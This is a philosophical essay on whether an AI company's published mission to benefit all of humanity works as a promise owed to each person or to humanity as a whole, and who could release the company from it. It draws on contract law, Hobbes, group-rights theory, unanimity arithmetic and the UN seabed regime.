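# A promise to benefit all of humanity: is it owed to each person or to humanity as one body?

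## What a promise is, who holds it and who can release it

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence say their purpose is to benefit humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its 2018 Charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The Charter also commits the company to a list of principles, one of which includes the statement that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, looks after another's affairs and must put the other's interests first. OpenAI (2026) restated the mission in a public policy agenda in June, and the OpenAI Foundation, the organisation's nonprofit side, states the same mission.

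Suppose that words like these amount to a promise. The person to whom a promise is made can usually release the person who made it. If OpenAI wanted to be released, it might have to ask the United Nations, a majority of the world's adults, or every living person, or there might be nobody to ask. That depends on who holds the promise.

A mission could reasonably be called a promise, though this is open to dispute. The legal scholar Martin Hogg, in *Promises and Contract Law*, defines a promise as a statement by which one person commits to a future performance that will benefit another, and he counts companies among those who can make one. A promise doesn't have to use the verb "promise". "Commit" or "pledge" will do in the right context, but "I will" is ambiguous because it may express only a prediction or a present intention.

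### The parties to a promise

Maya promises her friend Tom that on Friday she will drive Tom's father to a hospital appointment. Maya is the promisor, Tom is the promisee, and Tom's father is a beneficiary. These terms are standard in law. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reproduced by Open Casebook, defines the promisee as the person to whom the promisor addresses the commitment, and a beneficiary as anyone else whom performance will benefit. Often the promisee is also the person who benefits, and Hogg uses "beneficiary" to mean the promisee. In this example they are different people. If Maya forgets, Tom's father misses his appointment, but she made the promise to Tom.

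On Thursday Tom rings to say that his sister will do the driving. Maya is now free because Tom has released her from the promise (or "waived" it, which means the same thing). The father could not have released her in Tom's place. He can refuse to get into the car, and then Maya cannot give him the lift, but she would still do well to ring Tom.

A beneficiary can also come to hold a claim. According to *Contract in Favour of a Third Party* (Vogenauer, 2012), two parties in European contract law may agree to give a third either a mere benefit or an enforceable right. If they create a right, they can usually revoke it only until a certain point, which different model codes set at the third party's acceptance, their reasonable reliance on the right, or a declaration to them that it exists. If Maya had told the father directly that she would come, and he had cancelled his taxi, he might hold a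 similar claim against her, and Tom's phone call might no longer be enough to release her. The third party need not exist when the others make the contract, as long as they can be identified with adequate certainty later. This matters for humanity, many of whose members are not yet born.

### What release is not

Maya's duty also ends if she drives the father to the hospital. This is called performance, and Roman lawyers came to distinguish it from release. *Release* (Kleinschmidt, 2012) describes how certain Roman debts were created by a formal question and answer, and how paying them originally required another. Later, payment alone was enough, but creditors could still use the closing ceremony to release a debtor without payment. The jurist Gaius called this an imaginary payment.

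An excuse is different from a release. If the road floods on Friday morning and Maya cannot get through, she has not kept her promise and Tom has not let her off, but nobody would blame her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), John Rawls included "excusing conditions" in his rule of promising but did not describe them in much detail. An excuse may also be temporary. If the hospital moves the appointment to Saturday and the water has gone down, Tom can still expect her.

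Or suppose the road is clear, but Maya comes across an injured cyclist and takes her to a different hospital. Here a greater duty has outweighed the promise. Maya acted rightly, yet she owes Tom an explanation and perhaps a lift another day, which she would not owe him if he had released her. T. M. Scanlon separates justification from release in the principle he proposes for when an assurance creates an obligation. Under that principle, a person who has given the assurance must perform "in the absence of special justification", with a separate exception if the other person consents. So an AI company that abandoned its mission in order to avert a disaster might have a very good justification without having been released from its promise.

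Companies can edit their own documents, so they may try to change a promise by rewriting it. Maya might do the same by texting Tom on Friday that, on reflection, she had only promised to try. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that someone who can both bind and release himself is not bound. David Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, makes a related point about a promised lift home. If the driver could keep a right to change his mind and give a warning instead, he would not have given the passenger any authority over whether the lift takes place. A promisor can set conditions at the outset ("if my car is back from the garage") but cannot add them alone afterwards. Similarly, a company that publishes a new mission changes what it undertakes from then on, but any promise it had already made stands until the promisee gives it up, unless the company had reserved the power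 to amend it.

Roman law also had an agreement not to sue, which gave the debtor a defence in court but left the debt in existence. A promisee doesn't release anyone merely by keeping quiet. Kleinschmidt reports that in Austria, France, Germany and Switzerland, among other places, a court may not presume a release, and the creditor must have shown the intention unmistakably. Legal systems are more divided over whether the debtor has to agree. German and Dutch law treat release as a contract, while in Scotland and Spain the creditor's declaration is enough. The difference is small in practice, because systems that require a contract often treat the debtor's silence as acceptance. Treating the debtor's silence differently from the creditor's seems right for morality too. Maya may accept Tom's "don't worry about Friday" without replying, but she may not conclude from a week without messages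 that he has released her.

A promisee can normally release the promisor, but perhaps not always. In *Promises without release*, Pruss (2015) considers someone who promises an employee to fire them if they are inexcusably late again to a meeting with upper management. The promise would be pointless if the employee could waive it on arriving late, so either it was not a promise or some promises do not allow release. Owens discusses a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes again, whatever he says later. Owens doubts that this is a clear counterexample, and thinks most people would find it hard to say whether a tobacconist who gave in would wrong the smoker. The point of both promises is to hold even if the promisee later wishes otherwise, which is not obviously true of a promise to do people good.

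### Why the choice belongs to the promisee

Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their answers into four main types.

Normative power theorists hold that people can create duties directly, by communicating the intention to do so. H. L. A. Hart wrote that the promisee acquires a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in some matter. Owens adds that people often want this authority for its own sake, and not just to know what others will do. On this view, the promisee can use the authority either to insist that the promise be kept or to release the promisor. If Tom had to insist that Maya drive, he would hardly be in charge of whether she does.

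On an expectation theory such as Scanlon's, Maya would wrong Tom by leading him to count on her and then letting him down. If he agrees that she can stay at home, she does not let him down. Conventionalists such as Rawls compare a promise to a home run, which exists only because baseball has rules. They can treat release as a further rule of the practice of promising. Scanlon objects that breaking a promise would then seem to wrong everyone who relies on the practice, when intuitively it wrongs the promisee above all. Margaret Gilbert understands a promise as a joint commitment of promisor and promisee. Maya therefore cannot withdraw from it alone, and Tom's release can be seen as the consent she needs.

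These theories may well differ on whether a promise can be owed to people who have never heard of it. Most require some kind of "uptake" from the promisee, and expectation theories tend to require the most, because somebody who has never read a company's charter has formed no expectations from it. But all of them are compatible with the ordinary rule that the promisee can release the promisor, so we can't use any of them to work out who could release OpenAI until we know who the promisee is.

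### How the benefit spreads, and who holds the claim

A statement with a plural subject can be distributive, meaning it is about each member, or collective, meaning it is about the members taken together. "The guests each got a key" is distributive, because it is true only if every guest got one. "The guests filled the hall" is collective, since they filled it together and no single guest did.

The same contrast applies to promises. On a distributive reading of a promise to humanity, the company owes it to each person separately, so there are as many claims as people. On a collective reading, the company owes it to humanity as one body, which holds a single claim. The contrast also applies to the benefit. "Benefits all of humanity" might mean that every person gains, or that humanity gains on the whole. Even if everyone is to gain, it doesn't follow that everyone holds the promise. In Maya's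 promise, the father gains but Tom holds the claim.

A village by a river, with a firm that builds flood defences, gives all four combinations.

| | The firm owes the promise to the village as one body | The firm owes the promise to each household separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Each household benefits** | The firm promises the council that every house will stay dry. | The firm promises each household that its own house will stay dry. |
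| **The village benefits as a whole** | The firm promises the council that the village as a whole will prosper. | The firm promises each household that the village as a whole will prosper. |

If a firm promises a council that every house will stay dry and one cellar floods, the firm has broken its promise, but the family living there has to take the matter to the council. The council could even have waived the promise for that house over the family's objections. The family might then have a grievance against the council, but it couldn't accuse the firm of breaking a promise.

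Now suppose the firm promises each household that the village will prosper. If the village prospers but the baker goes bankrupt, the firm has kept its promise and the baker has no complaint under it. If the village declines, every household can complain, even one that grew rich. If 199 of the 200 households release the firm, it still owes the last one the prosperity of the entire village, because that is what it promised and there is no smaller portion to deliver. If it had promised each household only that its own house would stay dry, it would have just one house left to protect.

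Courts have had to choose between the columns of this table. In the 1920s a water company had a contract with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to supply the city's hydrants, and to supply homes and factories at fixed maximum rates. A fire spread to a warehouse and destroyed it. The owner sued, alleging that the company had known of the fire and failed to provide enough water pressure. Writing for New York's highest court, Cardozo (1928) rejected the claim in *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co*. He held that the company owed its duty as to the hydrants "to the city and not to its inhabitants". He reasoned that every sensible city contract benefits the public in some broad way, so an inhabitant who sues must also show that the company meant to be answerable to individuals. Some other contracts did show that intention. Where street railways had agreed to carry passengers for a stated fare, for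 example, any inhabitant could enforce the promise separately.

Cardozo reasoned in part that no company would risk having to pay for a whole burnt city in return for a trivial reward. That is a reason to limit damages, and it has less force for the question of who may complain of a breach or release the promisor. The distinction still carries over well enough, in that a promise can be for the good of a great many people without belonging to any of them individually.

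The village had a council, which made the left-hand column easy to fill. A village without one might still have held the promise in common, if the firm had given its word to all the inhabitants at an open meeting. And if the firm had only painted "For a better village" on its vans, perhaps nobody would have held anything. With these two possibilities added, there are four views of who holds a promise to benefit humanity, and each comes with its own rule of release:

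- Each person holds it separately. Anyone can give up their own claim and nobody else's, so that a full release takes unanimity among more than eight billion people.
- Humanity holds it as one body. No individual has a claim to waive, and a release has to come from a representative, meaning a person or institution with authority to act for humanity.
- People hold it jointly, as a single claim that belongs to all of them together, without forming a body distinct from themselves. They must then release it together, unless they have all accepted some other way of deciding.
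- No one holds it. There is then no claim to release, and whatever binds the company, if anything does, is closer to an oath, which some philosophers regard as binding without any counterparty.

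## The view that each person holds the promise separately

On the distributive reading, OpenAI's promise, if it made one, puts every person on Earth where Tom stood with Maya.

### Hobbes on the multitude

The classic argument for counting promises this way comes from Hobbes's *De Cive*, which distinguishes a multitude from a people. A multitude is many human beings, each with their own will. It becomes a people, or "one Person", only when its members agree among themselves to treat the will of one man, or of the majority, as the will of all. Until they do, nothing counts as the act of the whole. If someone reports that the people of a city have taken up arms, the report is true only of those who carry arms or consent to it.

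In a note responding to readers' objections, Hobbes writes that a multitude cannot promise, make a contract or acquire a right except "Man by Man", so that there must be "as many promises, compacts, rights, and actions, as Men". Humanity seems to be a multitude in this sense. States have signed treaties, but the world's inhabitants have never all agreed to treat anybody's decision as their own. If so, a company that makes a promise to humanity would be making it to each human being, because there is nobody else to receive it.

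The argument also needs a premise from an earlier chapter of Hobbes, that a right passes from one party to another only if the recipient accepts it. Accepting is an act of will, and a multitude has no will, so only its members can accept. But most people have never accepted anything from OpenAI, and many have never heard of it. If acceptance is necessary, people who haven't accepted don't hold the promise even individually. If it is unnecessary, as it can be for third parties in European contract law, humanity's lack of a will does not by itself prevent humanity from holding a claim.

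Hobbes might not have held the company to its promise in any case. He thought that people who promise a future gift for nothing in return are usually free to change their minds, since it would be unreasonable to hold the kind-hearted to every expression of goodwill. In his view, a man who promises often and seldom gives deserves only a rude nickname, "Doson", Greek for someone who is always about to give.

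The distributive reading can also be reached without relying on acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes the philosopher Peter French's distinction between organisations and aggregates, such as a crowd or the people at a bus stop. An organisation has offices, rules and a procedure for making decisions, and it remains the same organisation when its members change. An aggregate has no such structure, so any right we ascribe to it is just the rights of the individuals in it. If a driver promises the people at a stop to come back for them, the driver has promised each of them, and the queue holds no separate promise. Humanity has no offices or decision procedure, which makes it more like the queue than the bus company. But it lasts for centuries while its members come and go, so the comparison isn't perfect.

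### Why individuals might want their own claims

Suppose an AI company promises to make its medical discoveries available to everyone, then sells them only to the rich. The harm falls on the individuals who go without treatment. On the distributive reading, a woman who needs one of the drugs can complain in her own name, but on the collective reading she has to hope that whoever speaks for humanity takes up her case.

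In *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, Molina (2023) lists what comes with being owed something. It is fitting for the woman to demand that the company keep its promise and to blame it if it doesn't, and only she can forgive it for wronging her. Forgiveness is especially hard to delegate. If a United Nations official forgave the company on behalf of humanity, the woman could reasonably reply that the official was not the one who was ill.

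Some complaints against an AI company don't depend on a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts promissory duties, which people owe only to those they have promised, with the duty not to harm, which they owe to everyone. If a company's system carelessly cuts off a town's electricity, the residents can complain whether or not the company published a mission. The promise makes a difference where the company would otherwise have been free to keep the benefit to itself. The distributive reading therefore requires that the company made its promise to individuals, not just that individuals suffer when AI goes wrong.

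Human rights show that a claim can be universal without belonging to humanity as one body. Every human being has them, but most people think of them as belonging to individuals. If everyone has a right not to be tortured, it doesn't follow that humanity holds one such right and could waive it for an unpopular prisoner. The analogy is limited, because human rights don't arise from a promise, whereas a promisor can choose whom to promise.

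### How release would work

Molina compares a promise to a lock with one key, which the promisee holds. Suppose a woman in Nairobi tells OpenAI that she no longer holds it to its mission. Its duty to her ends, and she cannot later blame it for breaking its word to her. But the company still owes the promise to everyone else, and after a billion such releases it would still owe it to more than seven billion people. It would be free of the promise only once everyone had released it.

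Lenders often hold separate claims against the same borrower. In an example from Chapter 11 of UNIDROIT's model principles for international commercial contracts, three banks lend a company $12 million. If their claims are separate and their shares equal, each bank can claim $4 million. If one bank forgave its share, the borrower would still owe $8 million to the other two.

Safe AI can't be divided into shares as money can, and is more like the prosperity that the firm promised to each of the 200 households. A system that is safe for everyone else in Nairobi is safe for Amina too, so OpenAI would have just as much work to do if she released it from its promise to her.

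European lawyers have reached a similar result for things that cannot be divided. According to Meier's *Plurality of Creditors* (2012), the model codes let each creditor demand that the debtor perform for all of them. Some legal systems tried a compromise: after one creditor released the debtor, the others could still demand performance but had to pay for that creditor's share. This proved largely impracticable, and it is hard to see how anyone could price a one eight-billionth share of safe AI. The remaining option is that one creditor's release does not affect the others' claims. Lawyers increasingly regard such creditors as sharing a single claim, which might favour the joint reading, but a promisor can still promise the same indivisible thing to each person separately.

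Roman law had the opposite rule for certain creditors. Meier explains that each of them could release the debtor from the whole debt. That may suit business partners who trust each other. Applied to humanity, it would let any living person, including OpenAI's own chief executive, release OpenAI from its promise to everyone.

### The chance of unanimity

Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the United Nations projection for 1 July 2026 as 8.30 billion people. Suppose that OpenAI asks all of them for a release, and that each refuses with a probability of one in a billion, independently of the others. The probability that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the probability that a given person refuses and *N* is the number of people. For a very small *p*, this is close to *e*^(−*pN*). Here *pN* is 8.3, so the chance that everyone grants the release is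 about *e*^(−8.3), or one in 4,000.

With a population of 8.2 billion, the chance of unanimity would be 0.027%. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the UN's 2025 estimate as 8.23 billion, so one year's growth has made unanimity about 7% less likely.

One refusal in a billion is a very generous assumption, because it means that only about eight people on Earth would say no. Other assumptions give these results for 8.3 billion people:

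| Chance that a given person refuses | Expected number of refusals | Chance of unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 billion | 0.08 | 92% |
| One in 12 billion | 0.7 | 50% |
| One in a billion | 8.3 | 0.025% |
| One in a million | 8,300 | A decimal point followed by more than 3,600 zeros |

Families and congregations often decide together, which makes unanimous agreement more likely than if everyone decided independently. If the whole world always answered as one bloc, and that bloc refused once in a billion times, unanimous agreement would be almost certain. But some people will always misread the question, distrust whoever is asking or refuse on principle, and a single refusal is enough to prevent it.

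Hobbes reached the same conclusion without using arithmetic. He considered whether subjects could remove their ruler by all agreeing to cancel the agreements they had made with one another. He argued that if one person refused, the others would remain bound to that person, and he thought it unimaginable that every subject would agree. He also denied that a majority's consent naturally counts as everyone's. Hobbes was defending rulers and found this difficulty reassuring, but it would be an obstacle for an AI company that wanted to be released from its promise.

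### People who cannot decide for themselves

The calculation assumes that everybody can answer, but babies and people who are in a coma or have advanced dementia cannot. In Visic's figures, about 642 million people are under five, and about 2 billion, or 24.1% of the world, are under 15. A baby can neither release OpenAI from its promise nor refuse to, and silence does not count as a release. Unless someone else can act for the people who cannot answer, the chance of unanimity is zero.

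One response is that infants hold no claims, so the company doesn't need them to release it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two theories of rights. On the choice theory, only people who can control whether someone else performs a duty can have a right to its performance. On the interest theory, it is enough that the duty is there to serve their interests. The choice theory would help the company a little, since leaving out everyone under 15 would raise the chance of unanimous release to about 0.18%, if each remaining person had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing. But then the company would have promised nothing to nearly a quarter of humanity, many of whom will live with AI for longer than any adult. The moral case for individual claims started from the people who lose when a company breaks its word, and children can lose as much as anyone. Defenders of the distributive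 reading therefore have good reason to prefer the interest theory, which means they need guardians to act for the children.

It seems that one person can accept a promise for another. Hobbes says that we cannot make covenants with animals, which lack speech and understanding, and that we can make them with God only through people God has authorised to accept on his behalf. If an authorised person can accept a promise for someone else, presumably they can also release the promisor. But a baby can't authorise anybody, so a guardian's authority has to come from the law or from being a parent, and it exists for the child's sake.

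This limits what the guardian may give away. If a careless driver injures a child, the parents may drop the lawsuit in return for a fair settlement, because the child may be better off with the money than with years in court, but not as a favour to the driver. Similarly, a guardian might be entitled to give up a child's claim against OpenAI in exchange for something at least as good, such as a stronger guarantee from someone else. Giving it up for nothing because the guardian wants faster progress in AI looks like an abuse of the role.

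How much the child would lose also matters. Hobbes held that even an adult cannot sign away by contract the right to resist someone who tries to kill them. Releasing OpenAI from its mission gives up much less, because the company would still have the ordinary duty not to harm the child. The guardian would be giving up the promised benefit and any extra care the company had promised beyond that duty. Still, guardians may refuse more often for their children than for themselves, just as a parent who rides a motorcycle might not put a toddler on the back. People not yet born are a further difficulty if they count as part of humanity.

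### One person against everyone else

If each person holds the promise separately, one person could block a change that everyone else wants, which seems absurd. Suppose an AI company's mission has begun to get in the way of something better, and everyone alive except a man called Victor has agreed to release the company from its promise. Victor has nothing against the new plan, but perhaps he enjoys being able to stop it, or perhaps he wants to be paid $10 million to sign. His signature is worth a great deal once everyone else has signed, so anyone who foresees this has a reason to sign last.

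People accept a veto like Victor's in medicine, where a single patient can refuse a treatment against the will of many expert physicians (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). But the patient's refusal mainly affects the patient's own body, while Victor's affects the whole world. For this reason, Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, objects to extending informed consent from medicine to matters such as engineering projects, where giving every affected person a veto isn't realistic.

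The company, at least, is badly placed to complain about Victor, because it chose the terms. It could have made its promise to a named institution, set an end date or reserved a power to amend. Companies that borrow from many people at once plan for this. According to *The Trust Indenture Act*, a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, US law generally protects each bondholder's right to payment on the due date unless that bondholder consents to a change. But the terms may let holders of 75% of the bonds postpone interest for up to three years. UNIDROIT describes bonds whose trustees coordinate enforcement so that no single holder rushes to court, although the issuer still owes each holder separately.

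An AI company could even have kept the power to end its own obligation. Molina argues that people sometimes make "commitments", which they owe to another person but can end by telling that person so, and gives sexual fidelity between partners as an example. While the commitment lasts, the other person can demand that they keep it. A company that wanted to be answerable to everyone, but not for ever, might have made a commitment of this kind.

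This is a fair answer to the company but not to everyone else. The billions of people who want the new plan didn't write the promise, and they may be worse off because of Victor. Telling the company that it chose these terms is also somewhat circular, since whether it chose them is the point in dispute. A company that realised one refusal could bind it for ever would probably not have wanted to promise on those terms. Cardozo reasoned similarly about the water company. The harsher the consequences of the distributive reading, the more reason there is to doubt that a company meant it.

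A better reply is that the company doesn't always need a release. Molina allows that an unfair burden on the promisor may be a good reason for the promisee to release them, but on the usual view of promises the decision still belongs to the promisee. So even if Victor is wrong to refuse, the promise still stands. But a greater duty can outweigh a promise without any release, as it did when Maya stopped for the injured cyclist. The company is free of its promise only if everyone releases it, but the more people do, the weaker the reason it needs to justify breaking the promise. If only Victor has refused, abandoning the mission breaks the company's word to one man who has little to lose, and a much weaker reason could justify that than could justify breaking its word to 8.3 billion people.

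The company may also sometimes have an excuse. Hobbes says that when something we have promised turns out to be impossible, we owe "our utmost endeavour" instead. A company that found it could not benefit everyone would still have to do as much as it could.

Not every refuser is like Victor. The last people to refuse might be the inhabitants of a small island whom the new plan leaves out. They would be using the same veto, but hardly anyone would call them stubborn, and separate claims are appealing in large part because they protect people like them. The company would need a far better reason to override the islanders than to override Victor.

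Someone has to judge whether the reason for breaking a promise is good enough, and these replies do not remove that problem for the distributive reading. Tom decides whether to release Maya from her promise, but she decides whether to break it to help the cyclist, though Tom can dispute her decision afterwards. If an AI company cannot get everyone to release it, it can abandon its mission only by judging its own reasons sufficient, and it may have billions of dollars at stake. Even if it decided correctly, it would owe an explanation, and perhaps some compensation, to the islanders, to Victor and to every toddler whose guardian had refused.

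## The view that humanity holds the promise as one body

On the collective reading, Victor cannot hold anyone up because he has no claim of his own. Like the islanders and the toddlers, he is only a beneficiary of the company's promise to humanity.

### What only humanity could lose

If humanity holds the promise as one body, no single person can veto releasing the company from it. That counts for something, since a company is more likely to have meant a promise it could one day get out of. A better argument is that some things an AI company might promise don't belong to anyone in particular. Suppose that over the next two centuries people gradually stop having children, perhaps because they find AI companions easier to live with, and that the last generation lives long and contentedly. Nobody is killed, and the people who might have been born never exist, so they can't complain. If a company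 had promised that its AI would be good for humanity, it would be natural to accuse it of breaking its word, but hard to name anyone it had let down.

In *Rights and Goods* (1984), the moral philosopher Virginia Held argued that we have "obligations to humanity collectively, to bring about its continued existence". Hartney (1991) quotes this claim in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* and reports that she thinks humanity has a corresponding collective right. Held's obligation doesn't come from a promise, so it would bind an AI company that had never published a mission. But if Held is right, a company can owe something to humanity as a whole, which the collective reading requires.

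Humanity also outlasts its members. Roughly 130 million people are born each year and 60 million die, so if OpenAI owes its promise to each person, its promisees change daily, whereas if it owes the promise to humanity as one body, it has the same promisee it had in 2018. Humanity might also gain from something that benefits nobody now alive, such as a cure that takes 150 years to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar gap between what is good for a football club and what is good for its players. The club may do better by dropping a player, who shares in its success as a member but would rather play.

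Hartney's paper gives several reasons for doubt. He denies that every duty is owed to someone, and he criticizes Wesley Hohfeld's influential analysis of legal rights for pairing each duty with a right. He complains that another legal writer ascribed many kinds of collective rights to society or the state merely because each duty needed a matching right. On Hartney's view, we might have a duty to keep the human race going without owing it to the human race, just as we might have a duty not to burn a Vermeer without owing it to the painting. The objection is weaker against promises, which are normally made to someone.

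Hartney also warns against comparing the end of a group with the death of a person. A group can end because its members die or because they stop belonging to it, and the two are morally very different. In an example he takes from Michael McDonald, the children of a linguistic minority would do better in life by switching to the majority's language, although their own might then die out. Hartney asks whether the minority has an interest beyond the combined interests of its members, or whether some members' interests merely conflict with those of the rest. The contented last generation raises the same question about humanity, which people cannot leave but can bring to an end by choosing not to have children.

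Some philosophers say that the group itself loses. Miodrag Jovanović defends "value-collectivism", the view that a group can have value apart from what it contributes to its members' well-being, though he has nations and religious communities in mind. Jan Narveson objects that only individuals literally have values or make decisions. The end of humanity might also be bad without being bad for anyone, including humanity itself. So a person can be horrified by the childless future and still doubt that humanity has a claim against whoever caused it.

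In *Group rights and shared interests*, Preda (2013) argues that interests can give a group a right only if the group has an interest that doesn't reduce to those of its members. Otherwise, it is more plausible that the members hold the rights individually. Humanity's survival is perhaps the best candidate for such an interest. Cheap medicine is a poor one, because each patient benefits separately. The collective reading may therefore suit a promise to protect humanity's future better than a promise to share out what AI produces, and a company's mission could well contain both promises.

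### What a body needs in order to hold a claim and release it

Peter French contrasts aggregates such as the bus queue with what he calls conglomerates, such as the Red Cross and the US Congress. He holds that a group is a moral agent only if it has purposes and plans, makes rational decisions about them, and changes its behaviour in response to events and criticism. If somebody complains about a Red Cross relief operation, an office receives the complaint and a committee may change the policy, but humanity has no office to receive a complaint about the state of the oceans.

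Christian List and Philip Pettit set similar conditions. A group agent needs something like beliefs and desires, and the ability to act on them with a minimum of rationality, above all consistency. They regard such an agent as a person if it can take on obligations, honour them and claim what others owe it. States, churches and companies can do all this.

A group can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. List and Pettit have studied at length how majority votes can contradict one another. Suppose humanity consists of three equal blocs, and everyone agrees that humanity should release a company from its promise if, and only if, the company's new plan is both safe and fair.

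| | Is the plan safe? | Is the plan fair? | Should humanity release the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Bloc B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Bloc C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds think the plan is safe and two thirds think it is fair, but two thirds oppose the release that should follow from those two judgments. An organised body can settle this by adopting a rule in advance. It might vote only on safety and fairness and accept whatever follows, which here would mean releasing the company from its promise against the wishes of most members. Or it might vote only on the release. Humanity has no such rule, so even if we knew what every person thought about OpenAI, we could not find out what humanity thinks by adding up the answers.

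Adina Preda, who accepts the choice theory of rights, argued in 2012 that a group can hold rights only if it is organised and has a procedure for making collective decisions, because only then can it act intentionally as a group. The speakers of a minority language may each have rights connected with it, but the minority has none unless it is organised. By the same reasoning, humanity as it now stands could not hold a promise as one body, and the collective reading would fail.

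The interest theory makes it easier for a group to hold rights. Keith Graham points out that a group can flourish, or suffer an injustice, without being able to act. Dwight Newman accepts that groups as different as churches and hockey teams can hold rights if they have central values and a structure that defines who belongs. Humanity's membership is unusually clear, but it is less clear that humanity is committed to any particular values.

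Nations show how a group might hold a claim it cannot exercise. Poland had no independent state for most of the nineteenth century, but people still thought of the Poles as one nation. Suppose that in 1850 a foreign emperor had promised the Polish nation its independence and then changed his mind. He would seem to have wronged Poland, not just each Pole. But he could not have got a release from the exiles in Paris or the landowners in Galicia, since none of them had authority to act for the nation. After 1918 there was a Polish government he could have asked.

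One might object that a promise is a special case. Someone can have an interest in clean air without controlling what factories do, but on Owens's view a promise exists to give the promisee authority over what the promisor does, and that authority seems pointless if the promisee can never use it. Yet a mother can promise her newborn son that she will always look after him, and it would be odd to tell her that she had promised nothing because he couldn't release her. The boy will grow up and be able to release her, while humanity may or may not acquire institutions that can speak for it. Until it does, its claim would be dormant, like Poland's.

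So humanity might hold the promise and still be unable to release an AI company from it. The company would then be worse off than on the distributive reading, under which it had a one in 4,000 chance of release on generous assumptions. This would also be bad for humanity, because nobody could complain on its behalf if the company broke the promise, unless the law authorized someone such as a state attorney general to do so. Neither problem arises if humanity has a representative.

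### What would make someone humanity's representative

Suppose a man tells the firm building a village's flood wall that the village no longer wants it. The firm would be unwise to stop work before questioning him.

One question is whether he has any authority to act for the village. Knowing what is good for it isn't enough. A hydrologist may understand floods better than the whole council, but that doesn't give her the authority to cancel the wall.

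The council clerk's authority must also extend to releasing the firm from its promise. He may be entitled to inspect the wall, approve the materials and chase the firm about delays without being entitled to release it. Likewise, someone who hires a debt collector to recover a loan has not authorised the collector to forgive it.

The villagers would also want to know whether they can question the man afterwards, overrule him or replace him, and whether he owns shares in the firm. These tests of accountability and independence bear more on whether the village ought to accept his word than on whether it counts as the village's word, which depends on authorisation and a suitable mandate. A council whose members owned shares in the firm might have the power to release it from its promise, but a court might then have good reason to set the release aside. For humanity, the test of independence has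 to exclude those who would gain from the release in a way that most people would not. It can't exclude everyone with a stake in AI, because everyone has one.

Authorisation is the hardest to obtain. If every human being has to give it, each of the eight billion again has a veto, only at an earlier stage, because Victor can refuse to authorise anybody. This is Hobbes's point that a multitude becomes a people only when its members agree to it. But a baby can get a guardian by law without choosing one, and perhaps humanity could get a representative in the same way. States have tried something like this for the deep seabed.

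### The deep seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area". Article 137, in *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, vests all rights in the Area's resources, which include valuable metals, "in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority is the International Seabed Authority. No state, company or person may appropriate any part of the Area.

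This is very close to the collective reading, because humanity is the single holder and has a named representative. However, the Authority must provide for the financial proceeds to be shared equitably, with particular attention to developing countries, so it is like a village council that holds a promise that every house will stay dry.

The United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority* automatically makes all parties to the Convention members of the Authority. The parties include the European Union and most of the world's states, so the Authority has broad authorisation, but it came from governments, some of which have never faced a free election. The United States has not joined, so its roughly 340 million people have not authorised the Authority even indirectly. The Convention is also ambiguous about whom the Authority serves. Under Article 137 it acts for mankind, while under Article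 157 it is the organisation through which the member states "organize and control" what happens on the seabed.

The Authority has wide powers, but it cannot release anyone from the promise. It can contract with mining companies, bring proceedings against those that break the rules, and issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. It can let companies sell the minerals they bring up, but it cannot give away the resources themselves, which Article 137 makes inalienable. The parties also agree, in Article 311(6) of the United Nations' *Part XVII Final Provisions*, not to amend the basic principle that the Area is the common heritage of mankind or join any agreement that departs from it.

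They can change seabed rules other than the common heritage principle, though not easily. The Authority's 36-member Council must approve an amendment without any formal objection, and the Assembly of all members must also approve it. The amendment binds all parties, including any that opposed it, one year after three quarters of them have ratified it.

Humanity's representative for the seabed can enforce humanity's claim but can't release anybody from it. This arrangement is coherent, and it may be wise, because a representative with the power to release people could be bribed to use it. A similar body for AI could approve changes in how a company keeps its promise and pursue the company for breaking it, but not release the company from it.

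Under the general law of treaties, the parties to a treaty can end it if they all consent. If the parties to the Convention promised only one another to respect the common heritage, they could therefore release one another and abandon the principle. If they also owe this to mankind, they couldn't cancel it among themselves, just as two business partners can't cancel a debt to their bank. Article 311(6) doesn't settle which is right. Any state can leave the Convention on a year's notice, but it keeps whatever duties it has under international law independently of the treaty.

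Accountability works through governments. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, so Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and that majority must include more than half of the members taking part in the session. A quorum is a majority of the members, so in principle just over a quarter of them could decide a question on behalf of mankind if the rest stayed away or abstained. But the Assembly can do little alone. Wolfrum (1995) explains that for many questions one organ has the right to propose and another the right to decide, a division that states strengthened in a 1994 agreement.

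The Authority is less independent than a child's guardian should be, and states designed it that way. Four of the Council's seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, four to countries chosen from the eight that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters of the same minerals. These twelve seats, a third of the total, belong to countries with a commercial interest, some in mining the seabed and others perhaps in keeping its metals off the market. Under the 1994 agreement, part of which appears in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 3. Decision-Making*, the Authority must try to reach consensus before it votes. If the Council does vote on a question of substance, three of the four countries in any of these groups can block the decision. Powerful states might not have accepted the regime on other terms.

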